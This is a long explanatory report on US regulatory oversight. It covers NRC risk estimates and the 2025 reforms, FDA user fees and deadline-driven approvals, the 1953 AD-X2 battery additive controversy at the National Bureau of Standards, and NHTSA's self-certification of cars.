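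No regulator could verify the core-damage figure by observing reactors. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 reactor-years would require about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take the roughly 95 reactors in the United States more than 300 years. American reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years, with one core-damage accident at a large commercial plant. That record is statistically compatible with a true rate from about one in 900 to one in 200,000 reactor-years. Engineers have also changed the plants since 1979, so the record partly describes older versions of them.

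The difficulty is greater for new designs. NuScale calculated that faults inside the plant would damage a module's core less than once in a billion years. At such low frequencies, the chance that the analysts have left something out can easily exceed the risk they calculated. The boron problem shows that experienced engineers can overlook an accident path. Risk assessments are more reliable for comparing two versions of a plant, or for finding its weakest component, because some errors affect both sides.

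### The 2025 order and the NRC's independence

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, in which he accused the agency of guarding against remote risks without regard to the downsides of its caution. He cited the collapse in reactor construction. Of the reactors the government approved between 1954 and 1978, 133 were completed, but only two of those approved since then have entered commercial operation. He also argued that extreme caution about nuclear power leaves people breathing pollution from other fuels.

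The slowdown is real, but the figures do not show that the NRC caused it. Utilities cancelled many orders in the 1970s and 1980s as costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than expected. NuScale's first project failed after the NRC had approved a design.

Trump told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to decide on each new reactor application within 18 months. He also told it to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security alongside safety. Congress had already required the agency, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Neither change repeals the adequate protection standard.

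The president also gained more influence over the people who write the rules. The NRC is an independent agency. Its commissioners serve fixed terms, and by statute a president may remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit significant rules to the White House for review, and the NRC is complying, according to a summary of one of its meetings. The May order gave the White House budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, a part in rewriting the rules. In June Trump dismissed the commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said that Trump had given no cause.

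Supporters of such control argue that voters can hold a president responsible for a regulator's failures, but not an unelected commissioner. The main objection, which goes back to 1974, is that the same authority should not both promote the industry and regulate it. The May order set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050, so the president now promotes the industry while supervising the rules meant to restrain it. White House review can also cause delays. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), the budget office had held one NRC proposal, on environmental reviews, for 84 days by June 2026.

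### New rules for reviews and radiation

Power Magazine reports that the NRC usually completes three to six rules a year but had 33 in progress in May 2026. It had already finished Part 53, its first new licensing framework for reactors in decades, which it describes as flexible enough for many kinds of technology (NRC, 2026). A broader overhaul of licensing and oversight was still a proposal in September, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

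Several of the changes affect what evidence a review uses and who checks it. In October the NRC decided that applicants could use data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military had demonstrated. Trump had wanted the NRC to examine only the new risks of commercial use. The final rule is more cautious. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences from the demonstration reactor that could affect safety.

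Hearings will now begin while the staff are still reviewing an application, and most should finish in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). This should save time, but objectors may have to prepare some arguments before they see the staff's final conclusions.

In November the NRC also announced that its advisory committee would concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). A design as unusual as NuScale's first reactor should still qualify for the committee's review. The greater danger is that staff will classify a design as familiar and miss a problem the committee would have noticed.

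The most direct change to a safety standard concerns routine radiation. Existing rules set maximum doses and also require plants to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose adds a cancer risk proportional to its size. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that researchers struggle to separate cancers caused by low doses of radiation from all the others. The model therefore extends a line from high doses to low ones, much as the Red Book's cancer models did. In his order, Trump called the model scientifically unsound, but in 2021 the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon it.

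*As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed in July 2026 to drop ALARA and keep the dose limits. Plants would instead take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the limit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would remove ambiguity without lowering the standard. Companies also have their own reasons to keep doses down, because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Kathryn Higley, who leads a national council on radiation protection, said too much caution can also do harm, because a worker in a respirator and full protective clothing may face more danger from heat than from a small dose of radiation.

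Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that ALARA already allows such trade-offs and that the NRC should improve it. He also objected to a proposal to raise the standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year, calculated for an imaginary person living at the plant's boundary. A common estimate based on the linear model is a 5% risk of fatal cancer per 100,000 millirem. On that estimate, each year of exposure would add a risk of 1 in 80,000 for the imaginary neighbour, up from 1 in 200,000. The NRC expects real doses to be much lower, because people live farther away.

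The dose limit for workers would stay at 5,000 millirem a year, while the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of 2,000. The NRC once decided that matching the international figure was not worth the cost, because workers' actual doses were already below it. Higley pointed out that ALARA had helped keep doses below that level, and said the United States may need to adopt the lower limit if it drops the principle.

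## User fees and review deadlines in drug and nuclear approval

By the late 1980s the FDA was struggling to keep up with new drug applications, which were becoming more numerous and more complex. Congress set the agency's budget one year at a time, which made it hard to plan hiring. Andrew Kish, an official at the FDA's drug centre, has recalled backlogs of overdue applications and too few staff to clear them (Eglovitch, 2025, *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*). Review times also varied widely between FDA divisions, so companies could not plan a launch, according to the *Primer* by the think tank American Action Forum.

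Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992. It let the FDA charge drug companies user fees to pay for reviewers, and in return the FDA promised to finish most reviews by a deadline. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To*.

### What companies pay and what the FDA promises

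The FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. Priority applications are for drugs that might significantly improve on existing treatments. If a drug has a new active ingredient, the FDA starts counting only after its 60-day acceptance check, so the company waits about twelve months for a standard application or eight for a priority one.

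The FDA can meet its review goal by refusing an application on time as well as by approving it. Its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* covers new active ingredients and biological products that companies submitted in the year to September 2024. The agency acted on time for 38 of 40 priority applications and 27 of the 29 standard ones that had come due. According to preliminary figures for all the applications filed that year, it approved 76% of the priority group and 68% of the standard group in the first round of review.

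For the year that began in October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit a drug application with clinical data, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. It also pays an annual fee of $416,857 for each eligible product already on the market. The annual fees are meant to raise 80% of fee revenue. Many applicants pay no application fee, mostly because their drug treats a rare disease or they are small companies applying for the first time.

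In 1993, fees paid for 7% of the cost of drug review. By the 2025 fiscal year they paid for 77%, or $1.36 billion out of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Congress wanted fees to add to public money, so the FDA can collect them only if it spends at least as much taxpayer money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. That minimum was $288 million in 2025, and the FDA spent $399 million. But because the minimum is based on the much smaller programme of 1997, fees have paid for most of the growth since then.

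### The negotiations for 2028–2032

The FDA's authority to collect fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the drug industry over review goals, meetings, hiring and fees, and writes its promises into a "commitment letter". The FDA must also consult patient and consumer groups at least once a month and publish minutes of its meetings with industry.

The current law expires at the end of September 2027. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists more than 50 negotiating sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patient and consumer groups. Many of the industry sessions covered narrow technical subjects, but companies still had far more opportunities to influence the wording than patient and consumer groups did.

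One dispute was over the FDA's fee-funded payroll for drug review, which rose from $918 million to $972 million even though the government cut the agency's staff in 2025. In February 2026 the industry's negotiators asked the FDA to explain the increase, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII*. The FDA attributed it to severance pay, payouts for unused leave, hiring before the cuts and an unusually large pay rise in 2024. Some of the companies' fees had therefore gone to departing employees. The agency warned that severance payments could continue until July 2026.

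The FDA published the proposed agreement in August 2026. According to a second article by Eglovitch (2026), *PDUFA VIII*, the agreement leaves the main review goals unchanged and reserves money to restore staffing to its 2025 level. The FDA could spend that reserve only on hiring and keeping drug review staff. Both main industry groups supported the agreement.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a proposed change that would give reviewers some relief from the deadline. If inspectors find problems at a drug factory, the FDA could extend the review once, by three months, while the company responds. At present, such problems can lead to a refusal and another round of review.

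The FDA also wants Congress to halve the application fee for companies that run at least one early trial in the United States. This discount would use the fee to promote domestic research, since an American trial does not make an application cheaper to review. The health secretary must send the final agreement to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*.

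If Congress fails to renew the law in time, the FDA can no longer collect most of the money that pays for drug review. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade group, notes that in past cycles layoff notices were prepared for thousands of reviewers because the deadline was approaching.

### Why a small loss of staff can cause a long delay

Suppose a single team reviews applications that arrive at random times. Each review takes one month on average, though some take much less and others much more. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from arrival to decision is one month divided by the share of time the team is idle. If the team is busy 80% of the time, the average is 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 months. If it is busy 95% of the time, the average is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months.

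The team cannot use a quiet week to review applications that have not arrived. When several arrive together, it needs spare time later to catch up, and a team that is nearly always busy has little. Delays are shorter if every review takes exactly one month, but they still rise steeply as the team gets busier.

| Share of time the team is busy | Average time if reviews vary in length | Average time if every review takes one month |
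|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 months | 1.5 months |
| 80% | 5 months | 3 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 5.5 months |
| 95% | 20 months | 10.5 months |

If the team at 80% loses 15% of its staff, it can finish 0.85 reviews a month, while 0.80 new applications still arrive. The average time quadruples to 1 ÷ (0.85 − 0.80), or 20 months. If the team lost 20% of its staff, the backlog would keep growing.

The FDA has many teams and can move some reviewers between them, which reduces delays. It also has deadlines, so it can't just let the queue grow. An overloaded team has to spend less time on each application, find grounds to send more of them back, or miss its deadlines.

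### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They suspected that reviewers were rushing to meet the PDUFA goals, so they compared drugs the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They reported that 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

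The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings but said that others were missing from the agency's records. He published the data and a corrected analysis. The corrected analysis, described in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*, covered approvals from 1993 to 2005 and found serious safety problems in 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines and 5% of the 226 others.

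Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If the near-deadline drugs had been as safe as the others, about four would have had problems. The finding therefore depends on roughly nine drugs, so a few errors in the records could considerably change the size of the effect.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with more data, starting with the timing of 1,034 FDA drug approvals since 1950. After Congress introduced fees and deadlines, priority drugs still under review were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, just before the deadline, as in the fourth. By the eighth month the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Earlier drugs showed no such surge, which is strong evidence that the deadlines changed when reviewers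 made decisions.

The safety analysis covered 337 drugs that companies had submitted between 1993 and 2006. The odds of a later black box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Near-deadline drugs therefore appear to have had more safety problems, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

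The findings also do not prove that rushing caused the problems. Difficult applications may take all the time available, and their drugs may be more dangerous however they are reviewed. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, priority status and how many drugs for the disease already existed, but they could not adjust for reviewers' doubts. However, their comparison group included drugs that had missed the deadline, and many of those were presumably difficult too.

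Rushing could plausibly do harm at the end of a review, when officials settle the wording of warnings. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained about hurrying to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted outside advisers less often after deadlines took effect. But they found only weak evidence that near-deadline drugs were less likely than others to go before an advisory committee.

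Later research suggests that removing official deadlines would not end the rush. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. About a fifth of approvals come in December, compared with a twelfth if they were spread evenly, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). The drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospital stays, life-threatening incidents and deaths. This supports the idea that hurried decisions are worse, though harder cases may again explain some of the difference.

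None of these studies shows that the 1992 law did more harm than good. The economist Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under PDUFA had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that withdrawn drugs could have caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The benefit estimate depends on how much good the new drugs did, but even if safety problems did increase, the harm could be smaller than the gain from earlier treatment. The deadline is also looser now, because the FDA starts the clock for new active ingredients 60 days after a company submits the drug, rather than at submission, as it did for the drugs in Carpenter's studies.

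### Hourly fees and fixed deadlines for reactors

The NRC gets an even larger share of its budget from the companies it regulates. By law it must recover nearly all its costs through fees, apart from some excluded activities. Companies pay an annual fee for each operating reactor, and applicants pay for the hours that staff spend on their applications. The NRC's 2025 fee rule set the standard hourly rate at $318.

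A drug company pays the same fee however many questions reviewers ask, while a reactor company pays for the time each question takes, on top of what it pays its own engineers to answer. Hourly billing gives applicants a reason to submit complete work, but it also makes a new design expensive to review, because the first applicant pays for NRC staff to learn how it works. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress removed much of the agency's overhead from the fees for advanced reactors, whose developers have paid $148 an hour since October 2025. At that rate, a 100,000-hour review costs $14.8 million, down from $31.8 million.

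The NRC bills applicants by the hour, but longer reviews do not give it more money to spend. Congress sets its budget, and the agency reduces the annual fees on existing plants when it collects more from applicants. Longer reviews do not cost the agency anything either.

Congress and President Trump have tried to change that with deadlines. The ADVANCE Act requires a decision within 25 months on certain applications that use an already approved design at or beside an existing nuclear site. Besides the 18-month limit for new reactors, Trump's May 2025 order set a one-year limit for deciding whether an existing reactor may keep operating. It also directed the NRC to enforce the deadlines by capping the hourly fees it can recover. This would give the NRC a financial reason to finish on time, because it could not bill applicants for work beyond the cap.

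NuScale's first reactor shows the difficulty with setting a single time limit for every design. An 18-month review would have ended in September 2018, but the advisory committee didn't raise the boron problem until 2020. Reviewers on a shorter schedule might have found it sooner, especially if NuScale had submitted a more finished design, but they would have had much less time to look for it.

Nobody could repeat Carpenter's drug study for reactors, because the NRC licenses very few new reactors and serious accidents are rare. Carpenter had hundreds of approved drugs, with enough withdrawals and warnings to compare.

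### Capture or funding

Critics of user fees worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Drug companies pay for most of the FDA's review work, and every five years the agency needs a new agreement that the companies will support in Congress. Its promises to them mostly concern review speed and meetings. According to the FDA (2026), consumer and patient representatives at an April 2026 meeting objected that the proposed agreement had no public health metrics to show whether fees were producing safer drugs. Some also worried that the emphasis on efficiency would overshadow safety.

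The way the fees work makes it unlikely that companies buy approvals. A company pays its application fee on submission, before the FDA decides. Another approval also adds little to the FDA's revenue, even though the agency collects an annual fee of about $417,000 on an approved drug that is on the market and nothing on a rejected one. The FDA sets a revenue target each year and divides it among the products it expects to charge for, so one more approval mainly reduces the fee for everyone else. A company also cannot take its application to a more lenient agency, as it could with private testing laboratories.

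Fees also protect the agency from some kinds of political pressure. The FDA had $414 million in unspent fees at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, most of which it could use to keep reviewing drugs if Congress failed to pass a budget. If taxpayers paid for everything, drug companies could still lobby the politicians who set the budget. In a 2003 study, Carpenter and other colleagues found that approval times depended on the number of FDA staff, not on the source of their pay.

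The NRC depends on industry money even more than the FDA does, yet its applicants and the president accuse it of being too strict. Fees alone evidently do not make a regulator lenient. The drug industry's greater influence comes from negotiating the FDA's review goals. Congress could keep the fees and reduce that influence by setting the goals itself, or by requiring the FDA to report safety problems among drugs approved near their deadlines alongside its record of meeting deadlines.

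## The National Bureau of Standards and the battery additive AD-X2

The FDA and the NRC come under pressure because they can refuse an application. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory that is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had no power to approve or ban a product. The Secretary of Commerce still forced out its director in 1953, after a long dispute over a battery additive that the Bureau had found useless.

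### What a measurement laboratory does

A national measurement laboratory keeps reference standards for units such as the metre, the kilogram and the volt, and compares other people's instruments with them. For example, factories sent the Bureau their gauge blocks, which are pieces of metal of accurately known length, and the Bureau measured each one with light waves. The factory could then use that block to check a second one, and use the second to set its shop-floor tools. A measurement is traceable if an unbroken chain of such calibrations connects it to a reference standard.

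Each calibration can introduce some error, so each result needs a stated uncertainty. Suppose the laboratory measures the first block to within 0.03 micrometres, and the factory's own comparison adds an independent uncertainty of 0.04. The uncertainty in the second block's length is:

√(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 micrometres.

The laboratory can report that figure, but it cannot say whether 0.05 micrometres is good enough for the factory's product or what to do with a part that measures just over the limit.

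Congress told the National Bureau of Standards to maintain standards, develop test methods, advise other agencies and publish data. It left product approval to agencies responsible for particular industries, such as the FDA. Even for shop scales, the Bureau only recommended rules, which the states could then make law. The Bureau, now called NIST, houses the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, and still has no general power to approve products.

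In the early 1950s, product testing took about 1% of the Bureau's budget, and more than half of that was spent on checking cement. The Bureau tested brand-name products almost entirely for other government agencies, gave its reports only to the agency that had requested them, and avoided naming brands in public. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome* explains that officials did not want to endorse or condemn any product.

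### Jess Ritchie's powder

When a lead-acid car battery discharges, the material on its plates turns into fine crystals of lead sulfate, and charging turns them back. If the battery stays flat for months, the crystals grow large and hard. The battery is then "sulfated" and difficult to charge.

Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer in Oakland, California, sold a powder called AD-X2 that he said would prevent batteries from sulfating and revive about 70% of discarded sulfated ones. He had developed it with Merle Randall, a well-known retired chemistry professor. The Bureau's chemists found that the powder consisted almost entirely of magnesium sulfate (Epsom salt) and sodium sulfate (Glauber's salt). The Bureau had been testing similar mixtures since the 1920s and had issued a leaflet in 1931 saying that battery additives did not work.

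Ritchie wanted the Bureau to exempt AD-X2 from that judgement. The Bureau refused to test the powder for a private company, but in 1949 its chief battery scientist, George Vinal, quietly tested it anyway and found no benefit. The Bureau kept the result to itself, so Ritchie could keep telling customers that the leaflet did not apply to his product. In 1950 the Bureau departed from its usual practice and let the National Better Business Bureau, a business-funded group that campaigned against misleading advertising, announce that AD-X2 had failed.

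The Bureau published a fuller report on additives, Circular 504, in January 1951. Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 by the end of the year. He asked his distributors to write to their senators, and 28 senators contacted the Bureau in six months. Meanwhile the Post Office, which could cut off a fraudulent company's mail, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, were asking the Bureau for more tests.

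### The blind test of June 1952

Allen Astin, the Bureau's new director, hoped to settle the matter with a test based on Ritchie's own procedure. According to its *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), the Bureau obtained 25 heavy-duty batteries that had sat in a naval depot for about four years. Ritchie approved 16 of them, and a repair shop rewired each as two smaller batteries, making 32.

Astin used random numbers to choose 16 of the 32 batteries for treatment. In six cases, one half of an original battery got the powder and the other half did not. Astin added the powder with one helper from outside the battery laboratory, and only he knew which ones he had treated. The technicians took no readings before charging began, because the powder makes the acid slightly denser and a change in the readings might have revealed which batteries had been treated.

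After about four days of charging on Ritchie's schedule, the technicians discharged 22 of the batteries, beginning at 300 amperes, roughly the current needed to start a car. They took the other ten apart, and nine judges, including Ritchie, compared the plates without knowing which ones Astin had treated. The judges found no significant difference.

The table shows the electrical results in watt-hours, along with those from a later test that used weak acid or water and included a plain mixture of the two salts.

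| Test | With AD-X2 | Untreated | With plain salts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1952, total output per battery | 208.3 | 205.9 | – |
| June 1952, output at 300 amperes | 126.0 | 132.5 | – |
| January 1953, output per cell in weak acid | 9.69 | 9.33 | 9.42 |
| January 1953, output per cell filled with water | 7.29 | 7.21 | 8.53 |

The only statistically significant difference in the table is at 300 amperes, where the treated batteries did slightly worse.

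A test that finds no benefit may be too crude to detect one. The most precise comparison used the split batteries, where the treated halves delivered an average of 0.84 watt-hours less than the untreated halves, with a standard error of 1.5. Technicians discharged only five pairs, so the 95% range runs from about 5 watt-hours worse to 3 better. Any gain in output was therefore unlikely to exceed 2%.

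The Bureau also measured how much the acid's density rose during charging, which shows how well a battery is taking the charge. Astin had treated both halves of five of the original batteries and neither half of five others. The density rose more in the untreated five. The Bureau's statisticians considered all 252 ways of dividing these ten batteries into two groups of five. Only seven gave the "untreated" group a total rise at least as large as the real one, so if the powder did nothing, a difference that large in favour of the untreated group would occur about 3% of the time.

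Ritchie rejected the results because the Bureau had changed his procedure. He had wanted technicians to replace some acid with water whenever the acid's density passed a certain level. The powder itself raises the density, so this would have diluted the treated batteries more often than the untreated ones. Astin thought they had agreed on a higher limit and equal treatment for all the batteries, but nobody had put the agreement in writing. Ritchie called the change "ruinous", although no battery reached the higher limit.

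### The rival test at MIT

Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Small Business then asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to test AD-X2. Harold Weber, a chemical engineer there, led the work and reported eight differences between treated and untreated cells. For example, the treated cells had more capacity and less sediment, and ran 2 to 5°F cooler while charging.

In December 1952 the committee issued a press release presenting these results as a vindication of Ritchie. In an analysis included in the release, Keith Laidler, a chemist who had worked for Ritchie and now advised the committee, said the tests showed "beyond reasonable doubt" that AD-X2 was valuable. The MIT report did not contain this conclusion. James Beattie, another MIT professor, had written in it that he could not connect the effects with any benefit in normal use, but the committee left his comment out.

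The Bureau tried to reproduce the eight findings but, NIST writes, could confirm only that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles. It also found that the powder could slightly increase a battery's output if the acid was very weak and the current low. According to Physics Today's *The Astin Case*, most of MIT's tests used 5 to 10 amperes, far less than a starter motor draws. Laidler had suggested that some trace ingredient made AD-X2 different from ordinary salts, but in the Bureau's tests a plain mixture of those salts behaved the same way.

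### The dismissal and return of Allen Astin

Sinclair Weeks became Secretary of Commerce in January 1953, promising to improve conditions for business. He had been on the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. On 24 February the Post Office issued a fraud order against Ritchie's company and began returning its mail to the senders. Three days later, at Weeks's request, the Postmaster General suspended the order.

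In March one of Weeks's assistant secretaries asked Astin to resign. Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau had not been objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place". He also ordered the Bureau to withdraw Circular 504. A Commerce official told the Bureau to burn every copy but settled for having them locked away. One of the Bureau's photographers copied the underlying data in case it disappeared.

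Scientists protested immediately. As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave, and the American Institute of Physics asked Weeks for a public explanation. Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery work, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused to take part unless Astin stayed for the time being. Weeks gave in on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation would have taken effect. Two weeks later Astin defended the Bureau's values before about 500 physicists, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024).

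Weeks reinstated Astin permanently in August, before the Academy's committee completed its report at the end of October. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* says the committee called the Bureau's battery testing "excellent" and agreed that AD-X2 was without merit. Ritchie called the report a "whitewash". The historian Martin (2025) concludes that the scientists' victory was political, because they never persuaded the sceptical senators that the powder was useless.

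### Influence without legal power

At the Senate hearings in June, Senator Homer Ferguson suggested to Astin that the Bureau could "regulate pretty well" through a Post Office fraud order. Astin replied that the other agencies did the regulating and the Bureau only found facts. He was right about the law, but Ferguson had identified why the Bureau was under attack: other agencies relied on its findings. Weeks said that the Post Office treated the Bureau as a "Supreme Court" in such cases. If Ritchie could discredit one laboratory's tests, he could weaken the case of every agency that relied on them. Ritchie did not attend the Post Office's hearing on the fraud charge, at which Astin and seven of his scientists testified.

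The Bureau could have protected itself better by being more open. It refused to give Ritchie details of the tests it did for other agencies, saying the results belonged to those agencies. Vinal also asked the National Better Business Bureau whether the Bureau should update its leaflet, and said that a request from the FTC might lead to a test of AD-X2. These contacts made the Bureau look like an ally of Ritchie's opponents, and the Senate committee questioned Astin about them. Ritchie would have had fewer grounds for complaint if the Bureau had published its method and agreed every change in writing.

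Outside review helped because the Academy could examine all the data, including MIT's. The MIT tests were also independent, but they confused the public more than they informed it, because the committee's staff interpreted them for the press. Reviewers need to judge both whether the measurements are sound and what the results mean for normal use.

Astin had almost no legal protection as director. He served at the president's pleasure, and only custom had kept earlier administrations from replacing directors. The scientists' protest worked partly because about 85% of the Bureau's programme was military research, which gave them leverage that staff at a laboratory testing only consumer products would have lacked. The head of the Bureau's weapons work warned that resignations could set back the guided missile programme.

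A committee led by Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended that the Secretary of Commerce and the Bureau's director divide responsibility for product testing so that the Bureau could limit itself to the science. The Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products.

### Whether the market's verdict should have counted

Ritchie sold about 500,000 packages, mostly to industrial customers, many of whom reordered. Senator Edward Thye, who chaired the hearings, told Astin that these buyers "can't be all fools". The challenge was reasonable, since experienced mechanics had money at stake and used the powder under real conditions.

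But the instructions for AD-X2 also told customers to clean the battery terminals, add water and charge slowly, which can revive a battery without any powder. Suppose 60 of every 100 flat batteries recover with these steps alone, and the powder has no effect. A garage that puts AD-X2 in all 100 will see 60 recover and may well credit the powder. If it follows the same steps for all 100 but adds the powder to only 50, about 30 will recover in each group, and the mechanics can see that the powder made no difference. Astin told Thye that a fleet owner's experience would mean something if he had treated half his batteries with AD-X2 and used both halves in the same way.

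Weeks had a stronger argument for field tests. The Bureau's laboratory tests lasted months and could not fully reproduce years of use. He also cited a 362-day field test by the private U.S. Testing Company that he said supported Ritchie's customers. But the Army had tried the powder on vehicle batteries, leaving some untreated for comparison, and found no benefit. The Bureau thought more field tests would be expensive and less precise, but a larger one with proper controls might have answered the senators' main objection.

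The regulators gave users' experience more weight than the Bureau had. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order in August 1953, citing disagreement over the powder's benefits and a lack of proof that Ritchie meant to deceive. The FTC brought its own complaint in 1954. In the Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of Pioneers, Inc., et al* (1956), the hearing examiner found the Bureau's tests honest and well designed, but doubted that laboratory results could settle how the powder performed in everyday driving. After 103 hearing sessions, he ruled that the users' testimony offset the scientific evidence, and the FTC dismissed the complaint in 1956.

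Ritchie then advertised AD-X2 as government tested and approved, and in 1960 the FTC ordered him to stop. He also sued the government for $2.4 million, but asked the court to dismiss the case after seeing the defence's evidence.

The Bureau had meanwhile begun a small field test at the Academy committee's request. In July 1953 its staff put an additive in three of six cells in the Bureau's power supply and returned all six to routine service. After ten and a half years, the treated cells had on average 3.5% of the capacity of the untreated ones.

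## Car safety and self-certification in the United States

Like the National Bureau of Standards, NHTSA does not approve products before they go on sale. But it writes the safety standards for cars and can order recalls, whereas the Bureau could not take AD-X2 off the market even when it found the powder useless. NHTSA therefore has much the same kinds of power as the FDA, but uses them mostly after the sale.

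### The system Congress created in 1966

Until the 1960s American car companies largely decided for themselves how safe a car should be. In the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, Congress told the federal government to set minimum standards, and the first ones appeared in February 1967. Each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be "stated in objective terms".

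NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) tells companies to use "reasonable care" when they certify their cars. It explains that the United States does not require type approval, in which a government certifies each model before sale. A company does not have to run NHTSA's tests. NHTSA (2020) restated its long-held position that the official test procedures apply only to the agency's own testing. A carmaker can rely on computer simulation instead, but the car still has to pass if NHTSA buys one and crash-tests it.

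The car magazine The Intercooler compares self-certification to letting a driver decide whether he is sober enough to drive, when one slightly over the limit may well get home unnoticed. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for American carmakers, calls the term "self-certification" misleading because the government writes the rules and tests cars afterwards. Which description is fairer depends on how often anyone checks that cars meet the rules.

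In the year to March 2025, NHTSA's contractors ran 118 tests on vehicles and 373 on equipment such as tyres and child seats, according to NHTSA's *Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance Quarterly Metrics*. Dealers sell hundreds of models, and each must meet dozens of standards, so most combinations of model and standard go untested in any given year. According to its *FY 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025), NHTSA spent $14.8 million on compliance in fiscal 2024 and requested $8.5 million for 2026, though it sought more money for investigating defects.

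NHTSA also has fewer people. Its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* lists the equivalent of 782 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025 and a budget for 590 in 2026. The agency requested 544 for 2027, but that further drop comes from moving some support staff to the Transportation Department's central office.

If a car fails a test, the company can examine the car, check the instruments and question the laboratory's staff. NHTSA's engineers then decide whether the evidence of a violation is strong. The company usually agrees to a recall. If it refuses, the agency holds a public hearing before the administrator makes a final decision.

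Companies announced 997 recalls in 2025, covering 31.3 million vehicles and pieces of equipment, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). Of these, 270 were for products that broke a federal standard and 727 were for safety defects. NHTSA says it influenced 123 of the recalls, for example by opening an investigation. Those recalls covered half of the affected products, averaging about 128,000 each, compared with 18,000 for the rest. Companies may need more pressure before they agree to an expensive recall, but NHTSA is also more likely to hear about a fault that affects many cars.

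A dangerous car can stay on the road after a recall, because the owner has to bring it in for repair. For vehicle recalls announced in 2024, the average completion rate was 73%.

One part of NHTSA, the New Car Assessment Program, only measures. It crashes popular models and gives them star ratings to help buyers choose. A car with a poor rating can stay on sale as long as it meets the standards.

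### One crash test and its pass mark

Federal Standard 208 covers how well a car protects its occupants in a crash. NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS 208, Occupant Crash Protection* (2005) combines it with the standards on windshield mounting, objects pushed through the windshield area, and fuel leaks, so a laboratory can check all four in a frontal crash.

In one version of the test, technicians belt two dummies the size of an average man into the front seats and run the car into a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour. Sensors in each dummy record what happens to its head, neck, chest and thighs. The chest, for example, may compress by no more than 63 millimetres.

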